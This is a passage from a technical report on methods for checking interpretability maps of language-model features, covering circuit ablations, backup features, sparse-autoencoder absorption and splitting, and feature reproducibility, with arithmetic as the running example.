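Like other ablations, removal tests need a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of parts. They measure

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

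They applied this to six tasks, including addition, in five small models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs mostly passed, but removing one task's circuit often harmed the other tasks just as much. Addition was an exception. When the team removed only the parts of the addition circuit that weren't in the circuit it was compared with, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

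### Backup features

Suppose features A and B both promote the right last digit, and either one is enough. If a researcher removes only one, the model still answers correctly because of the other, so testing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. She has to remove both together to see what they do.

A map should pass both the removal test and the keep-only test because a model may have backup features. Suppose features A and B each let the model add without the other, and the map contains only A. The map passes the keep-only test because the model can add with A alone, but it fails the removal test because the model can still add with B after A is removed. That failure shows that the map is incomplete.

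Some backups do little until another part fails. A well-studied example comes from *indirect object identification*, a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The known circuit has three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name, and eight "backup name mover" heads, which can take over from them. To find such backups for addition, one can compare the activity of later features before and after removing a feature and look for any that became stronger.

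When Li and Subramani removed the neurons that most consistently seemed to matter for identifying indirect objects, accuracy didn't change. Backup components could have compensated for the loss, but this task depends mainly on attention heads, so the neurons may never have been important.

### Averages and large operands

A high average can hide a complete failure on one kind of sum. Suppose a map works for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, except those where both numbers are 70 or more. It fails on 30 × 30 = 900 sums and still scores 91%. Such a failure is plausible, because most of the new errors with only the 28 neurons left in layer 18's MLP were on sums of two large numbers. The researcher should therefore plot the results of a keep-only test on an operand grid, with one cell per sum.

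uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. One was for the *greater-than* task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. They kept only the circuit, gave the rest of the model activity from a different prompt, and computed D for a million pairs of prompts:

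| Circuit | Average D | Largest D |
|---|---|---|
| greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| function arguments in Python | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The greater-than circuit did worst on years ending in high numbers such as 94, perhaps partly because of the test itself. Only five two-digit numbers are above 94, while the other prompt could contain a year like 1701, which allows almost any number. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the full model's. The indirect-object circuit had more serious problems, and its worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace.

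Researchers can test every sum of two-digit numbers, but for larger numbers they have to take a sample. According to the same paper, 1,049 random prompts are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on D that holds for at least 99% of all prompts.

Averaging over prompts can also make the map too small. For each prompt, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of neurons that seemed to matter most. That is more than 20,000 neurons, so many of them probably had little effect. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for a prompt were also selected for at least half of the task's prompts. Autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent across prompts. A map of the features that most sums share may therefore leave out much of what the model uses for a particular sum, such as 36+59.

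### What is left after subtracting the map

The researcher can look for a gap more directly by subtracting the mapped features' contribution, u, from the model's activity, x. She does this for many sums and trains a new linear probe to read, say, the last digit of the answer from x − u. If the probe succeeds, the model's activity contains information about that digit that the map doesn't account for.

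Because the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, subtracting a feature leaves part of its signal behind, where a probe may still detect it. It is therefore better to rescale the mapped features to fit x as closely as possible before subtracting them. The researcher also has to score the probe on numbers it wasn't trained on. Llama 3 has 4,096 coordinates and only 1,000 single-token numbers, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels on its training numbers. Even if the probe fails, the remainder may still contain the digit in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

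A successful probe is evidence that the map has a gap, but it doesn't show that the model uses the leftover information. To test that, a researcher can run 36+59=, keep its mapped features, and replace only the leftover with the one from 41+12=, whose answer is 53. If the model still answers 95, it doesn't seem to need the leftover for the last digit. If it answers 93, it is using a signal for the last digit that isn't on the map.

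The leftovers probably contain some structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text. In the Gemma dictionaries they examined most closely, a linear function of x explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, which wouldn't happen if the error were random noise. Weak activations weren't the main reason. The dictionaries seem to leave out whole groups of directions. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The researchers didn't look for digits or any other named property in the errors, so their results don't show how much arithmetic the errors contain.

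### Checks against a known answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a yardstick for autoencoders from labelled examples. They used the indirect-object task, where three attributes describe each prompt: the name to output, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the name to output is Mary" is the average activity on prompts with that property, minus the average over all prompts. Adding one vector per attribute to the overall average gives an approximation of the activity:

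x̂ = x̄ + v(output name) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

These supervised vectors passed a keep-only test and a removal test. The researchers could also use them to edit the model's activity, for example by subtracting the vector for John and adding the one for Mary.

The researchers then ran the same tests on sparse autoencoders. Ordinary autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on the keep-only and removal tests, while those trained on general web text did not. In the editing test, each edit could remove one feature and add another. Ordinary autoencoders did clearly worse than the supervised vectors, but TopK autoencoders trained on the task came close to them. An autoencoder whose directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so the learned directions matter. These results support training autoencoders on sums to map features for sums.

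One could build the same yardstick for addition from the table of 90 cells, using one average vector per cell and nine of these vectors for each sum. If even these vectors failed the keep-only test, finding a feature for every cell wouldn't be enough. Either the table would be missing a property, such as rough size, or the digits' contributions wouldn't combine by simple addition.

A feature map for the greater-than task can be compared with an existing explanation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 small lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, token accuracy was 59%, so this test alone shows that the transcoder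 misses a good deal.

The team made an attribution graph for the prompt with 1711, chose the features that contributed most to the ten likeliest answers, and then tested these on about 100 other starting years. Many features did promote later years, but they didn't match the known neurons closely:

| Feature | What it promotes | When |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | years above 12, and most strongly above 60 | for almost any starting year |
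| 461858 | years from about 10 to 30 | only for starting years from 6 to 14 |
| 349410 | years around 11 | only for the starting year 11 |
| 402486 | low years, the opposite of what the task needs | for starting years below 27 |
| 399423 | even years | for odd starting years |
| 456115 | multiples of 5 | not specified |

A map needs more than one prompt because some features are narrow. If there is a feature for the starting year 11, there are probably others for 38 and 74, and a graph for 1711 can't include them. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might also remove some seemingly irrelevant features. The comparison with known neurons was informal, since the team picked the clearest features by hand and didn't count how many of the neurons had a counterpart.

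### Properties nobody has listed

People wrote the table of digits, so it can't have a cell for a property that nobody has thought of. A map could fill all 90 cells and still miss the most important features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions, and Makelov and colleagues name their hand-picked attributes as a central limitation.

The objection is sound, and the Goodfire experiment provides an example. The feature that promotes even years after odd ones responds most strongly in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". It seems to represent opposites in general, and few people would have put that on a list of features for comparing years. The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku wouldn't have a cell in the digit table either, because each depends on the digits of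 both operands.

A table can also list properties that the model doesn't represent. In the chess model, even linear probes had an F₁ below 0.95 for 6 of 15 strategic concepts the researchers chose, such as pins. Low coverage of those concepts may be due more to the choice of concepts than to gaps in the dictionary.

The removal, keep-only and leftover-patching tests partly answer the objection, because they can show that something is missing, but not what it is. To find out, the researcher can rank the features in the dictionary by their effect on the answers, cross off those that already have a cell, and draw operand grids for the rest, starting with the largest effects. If a pattern appears, such as "both numbers are the same", she adds a cell for it and tests it on new prompts. The leftover has no features to rank, so for effects that come from it, she can search for the directions that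 change the answer most when patched and draw grids for those.

This works only for properties that matter on the chosen prompts. The indirect-object prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used mentioned only eight objects, so the circuit may also fail on objects that nobody has tested.

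## How to check a map of features for overlap

A map of features can also list one thing several times. If a search finds four features that are active on numbers ending in 7, the model may use that digit in four ways, or the dictionary may have split one signal into four features. To help tell which, a researcher can check whether the features are active on the same inputs, point in similar directions, have the same effect when ablated, and reappear in another dictionary.

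### Odd numbers and sevens

For shared inputs, the usual measure is the number of shared cases divided by the number of all cases:

J = (inputs where both features are active) / (inputs where at least one is active)

Suppose two features for "ends in 7" each miss ten of the 100 numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7, and no number is missed by both. Both features fire on 80 of the 100 numbers, and at least one fires on every number, so J is 0.80 and the features are probably near-copies.

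Every number that ends in 7 is odd, but the features "ends in 7" and "odd" share only 100 numbers out of 500, so J is 0.20. "Odd" and "below 500" are unrelated, yet they share 250 numbers out of 750, which gives a higher J of 0.33. Because J can miss that one feature contains another, it helps to also compute the share of each feature's numbers that belong to the other. All numbers ending in 7 are odd, but only 20% of odd numbers end in 7. If both shares are close to 100%, the features are probably duplicates. If only one is, the larger feature contains the smaller, and neither can replace the other. The test numbers need to be varied, because "ends in 7" and "odd" would look identical on a list whose only odd numbers are 7, 17 and 27.

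**Directions.** The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes each feature's highest cosine with any other feature in its dictionary and averages the results. A high average suggests that several features represent the same information.

A researcher should compare both the directions a transcoder's features read from and the directions they write to. For example, a lookup feature for 6 + 9 and another for 1 + 4 could both write "ends in 5", although no sum activates both.

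Two features can have similar directions without being duplicates. If the ten last digits lie on a single circle with period 10, the directions for 7 and 8 are 36° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81, even though no number ends in both. Adding equally strong circles with periods 2 and 5 lowers the similarity to 0.04.

Comparing features one pair at a time can also miss overlap. Suppose one dictionary covers a circle with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another covers it with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a cosine of only 0.5, but both sets lie in the same plane. Comparing the planes detects this overlap. If the columns of Q and Q′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each plane, the singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the angles between the planes. Here both are 1, so the planes coincide.

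To compare the effects of two features, a researcher ablates each one separately, records how the scores of all output tokens change, and then ablates both together. Suppose removing either one lowers the right answer's score by 2. If removing both lowers it by 4, their contributions add up. If removing both still lowers it by only 2, one feature may act through the other, as a lookup feature acts through a sum feature. If removing both lowers it by 10, the features are backups for each other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares ablation effects between separately trained dictionaries.

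### Splitting and absorption

The best-known source of overlap is feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a task that has a definite answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and then a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter at the word's token and looked for autoencoder features that detected the same letter.

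To measure splitting, researchers trained probes that could use only *k* features and increased *k* one at a time. If an extra feature raised the F₁ score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L in one dictionary, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, because one feature responded to lowercase "l" and the other to capital "L". For N, no extra feature raised the score by as much as 0.01.

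This kind of split is fairly harmless, since both parts are easy to find. But the measure could miss a very fine split. If each number ending in 7 had its own feature, adding the second feature would raise the F₁ score by only about 0.02, so the test would not detect the split.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F₁ of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 normally was on S words, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as feature 6510 normally did.

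Ablating feature 1085, the feature for "short", had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe, so the feature had taken over representing the first letter.

The training objective causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On this word, the activity is s + w. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, which adds 2λ to the L1 penalty. A single feature pointing along s + w can reconstruct the same activity with an activation of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. The S feature then has to stay inactive on "short", which it can do if its activation depends on the dot product of the activity with s −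 w, because (s − w)·(s + w) = 0. It still works as before on other S words.

Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result for any pair in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In a toy model with four known features, the autoencoder learned all four correctly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. TopK autoencoders showed the same pattern, because absorbing a feature frees one of the *k* latents that can be active on each input.

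To count as absorption, a case in a real model had to meet several conditions:

- The probe identified the letter, but all the main features for it were silent.
- The feature with the largest ablation effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect on the correct letter's score, relative to the other letters, was at least 1.0 larger than that of the next feature.

The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher for autoencoders with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. No autoencoder's features identified letters as well as the probes did.

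The rate probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature is only weakened. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt. A later measure in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also detects partial absorption, because it measures how much other features contribute along the probe's direction when the main ones fall short.

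### A hole at 747

No study in this report has shown absorption in a digit feature, but it could happen. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for numbers ending in 7 and another for the Boeing 747. Because 747 always ends in 7, the aircraft feature could absorb the last digit, and the digit feature would then not activate on 747.

On a list of the numbers from 0 to 999, the digit feature would still fire on 99 of the 100 that end in 7, missing only 747, and its AUROC would be 0.995. That miss would matter on the prompt 747+5=. If the aircraft feature is active there too, ablating the digit feature would have no effect, while ablating the aircraft feature could make the model get the last digit of 752 wrong. An attribution graph would then seem to show the model using an aircraft feature to add.

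A feature for James Bond could similarly weaken a feature for 7 on "007", but perhaps less completely, since the James Bond feature would also be active on text without a 7. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature's activation fell only from 1 to 0.67. A researcher who counts a feature as active above half of its maximum would miss this drop.

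"Odd" and "ends in 7" also meet the condition for absorption. If a dictionary has good features for numbers ending in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, these could absorb "odd" completely, leaving no feature for it. If only the feature for 7 absorbed it, the "odd" feature would be inactive on 7, 17 and 27, and J would fall from 0.20 to 0. Low overlap in activity therefore doesn't show that two features are unrelated. The check also has to look for numbers that the probe classifies as odd, where the "odd" feature is inactive and another feature writes along the probe's direction.

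### Training the dictionary again

If a feature belongs to the model rather than to one training run, it should reappear when the dictionary is retrained from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with cosines of at least 0.7.

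For an MLP in Pythia-160M, two runs with 32,768 features shared only 42% of them. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. For Llama 3 8B, runs with 131,072 features shared 30%. Features that recurred were easier to interpret on average, but some easily interpreted ones did not recur. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to short fragments of words.

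In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated autoencoder training 96 times on a middle layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. With TopK autoencoders, 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing the rare features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable, with 81% of features recurring almost always, but they reconstructed the layer's activity less well.

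Even when individual features don't recur from run to run, the subspace containing them can. The directions of the unstable features lay in a similar subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but each of those 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing.

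If a model placed its ten last digits on one circle, their directions would share a plane, and separate runs could produce different features in that plane. A researcher who finds that "ends in 7" doesn't recur should compare the planes before dismissing the feature. A strict one-to-one match would miss a shared plane. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, which can match one feature partly to several others.

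Finding the same feature in several training runs is also limited evidence. Absorption lowers the training loss, so a feature that fails to activate on 747 might well have the same gap in every run.

### Features that copy a neuron

A transcoder feature can also duplicate a neuron already in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that match a single MLP neuron. The activation of a gated neuron, Swish(x·w) × (x·v), is large and positive when x·w and x·v are both large and positive, and large and negative when x·w is positive and x·v is negative. Each neuron therefore has roughly two reading directions, w + v and w − v, so the researchers treated it as two possible features.

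They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its reading direction had a cosine above 0.7 with one of these and its writing direction had a cosine above 0.7 with the same neuron's output vector. (In some analyses they used 0.6.) They applied this to 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows five of them, with averages over the earlier or later half of each model's layers:

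| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, later half | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (less sparse version) | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |

Across all 13, the share of active features in the later half ranged from 14% to 59%, and it was above 50% in seven. On average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of the dictionary's activity than of the dictionary itself. The figures depend on the threshold and the layer. Two thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, with a threshold of 0.6, the share was 65%.

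In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as the neuron it copies, so it responds to only some of the inputs that activate the neuron. Most matched neurons had two or more features, usually one for positive and one for negative activations. A map that lists neurons and transcoder features together could easily count the same unit three times.

The researchers then trained pairs of TopK transcoders on that layer from different starting values. A feature recurred if the other run had one with cosines above 0.7 on both sides:

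| Features in the dictionary | Recur in the other run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Around 90% of the neuron features recurred at every dictionary size. About 9% of the other features recurred in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. A dictionary 30 times larger therefore added few reproducible features.

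One reason may be that the other features barely moved during training. Their reading directions still had a median cosine of 0.48 with the random directions they started from, compared with almost zero for neuron features. The other features also did little to help the transcoder match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

But the result doesn't hold for every kind of transcoder. With JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, a dictionary of 262,000 features contained 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the recurring features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. Most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU, so it would be wrong to dismiss everything in them that isn't a neuron feature.

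They also report that splitting and absorption don't appear in their transcoders by default. Paulo and Belrose likewise found no absorption in their MLP autoencoders, though they suspected the standard test might not suit these autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues studied the residual stream, so a hole like the one at 747 may be more likely there.

### Eighty-seven features for addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested what this means for arithmetic, starting from the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. In three transcoders for that layer, they selected the features that write largely into the 16 directions that carry the sum. They used the same rule as for the neurons, requiring ‖Rᵀd‖/‖d‖ to be at least 0.4, where d is the feature's direction and the columns of R are the 16 directions.

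The three dictionaries contained 50, 48 and 87 such features. In the third, 63 of the features had writing directions that closely matched the neurons' output vectors, and their operand grids had an average correlation of 0.78 with the neurons' grids. The other 24 were only loosely aligned with the output vectors, and just 10 of them were active on the sums at all.

| Removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy on sums |
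|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 24 loosely aligned features | no noticeable change |
| the 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The 87 features therefore account for most of what the neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone has no effect. But their own results give a reason to doubt this, since removing the 24 along with the 63 lowers performance by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 loosely aligned features seem to contain some of the same signal as the 63, so the model can do without them only while the 63 are in place. One could test this by removing the 63 together with 24 unrelated features that are equally active.

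### One curve, ten features

Some overlap comes from describing a continuous quantity with separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each feature's activation at each character count.

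Ten features from a dictionary of 10 million tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so these two share 11 counts out of 31 and have a J of 0.35. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strength showed where the count lay between them. The ranges became wider as the count rose.

The average activity for the 150 counts formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The ten features pointed to places along this curve, and a weighted sum of them reproduced it well, with slight kinks near each feature. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's activity in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line, so the model uses the curve. One can describe the curve as a single quantity or as ten overlapping features. They call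 the added complexity of the second description a "complexity tax", because it divides one simple operation into many interactions between features.

How finely a dictionary cuts a curve may depend on how it was trained. Michaud and colleagues' toy autoencoders cut a circle into as many arcs as they had features. In artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues found that the number of features active at once also matters. When it was low, unrelated curves shared features. When it was moderate, a compact group of features covered each curve. When it was high, several redundant features were active at every point.

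The line-length features were more consistent. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges, perhaps because every line starts at zero, which fixes where the first feature begins. Some splitting remained, with three features covering roughly 20 to 45 characters: one on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

A circle of numbers has no natural starting point. One dictionary might divide a circle with period 100 into ranges such as 28 to 37, and another into ranges such as 33 to 42. A feature for either range could seem to roughly represent a tens digit of 3, even though the dictionary set the range's limits.

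### Counting digit features

The line-length curve has 150 values, ten features, six dimensions and one underlying quantity, and all four are correct counts of something. A statement such as "the model has twelve features for the last digit" has the same problem. Here is an invented dictionary in which each last digit has its own direction, at right angles to the others:

| Features | Number of features | New directions |
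|---|---|---|
| ends in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 (one feature each) | 9 | 9 |
| ends in 7 in prices; ends in 7 elsewhere | 2 | 1 |
| odd; even | 2 | 0 |
| Boeing 747, which has absorbed the 7 | 1 | 1 |

This dictionary has 14 features but only 11 independent directions, ten for the last digit and one for the aircraft. The two features for 7 write the same direction in different contexts, and the direction for "odd" is the sum of the directions for the five odd digits. Four of the features are active on some numbers ending in 7, but the dictionary has only one direction for that digit.

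The number of directions also depends on the model. If the model stored digits only on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the features for the ten digits would span five dimensions plus a constant, but a dictionary could still contain ten digit features.

A map should therefore give the number of features, the number of independent directions and the share of features that recur in a second run. Before merging two features, a researcher should check that they are active on the same inputs, write in the same direction and have the same effect. The two features for 7 in the table would fail the first check, so she could keep both in the map but count one direction. Operator features should be checked in the same way, because any two operators share many of their most important neurons in Llama 3 8B. Separate searches for "plus" and "minus" could find the same feature under two labels.
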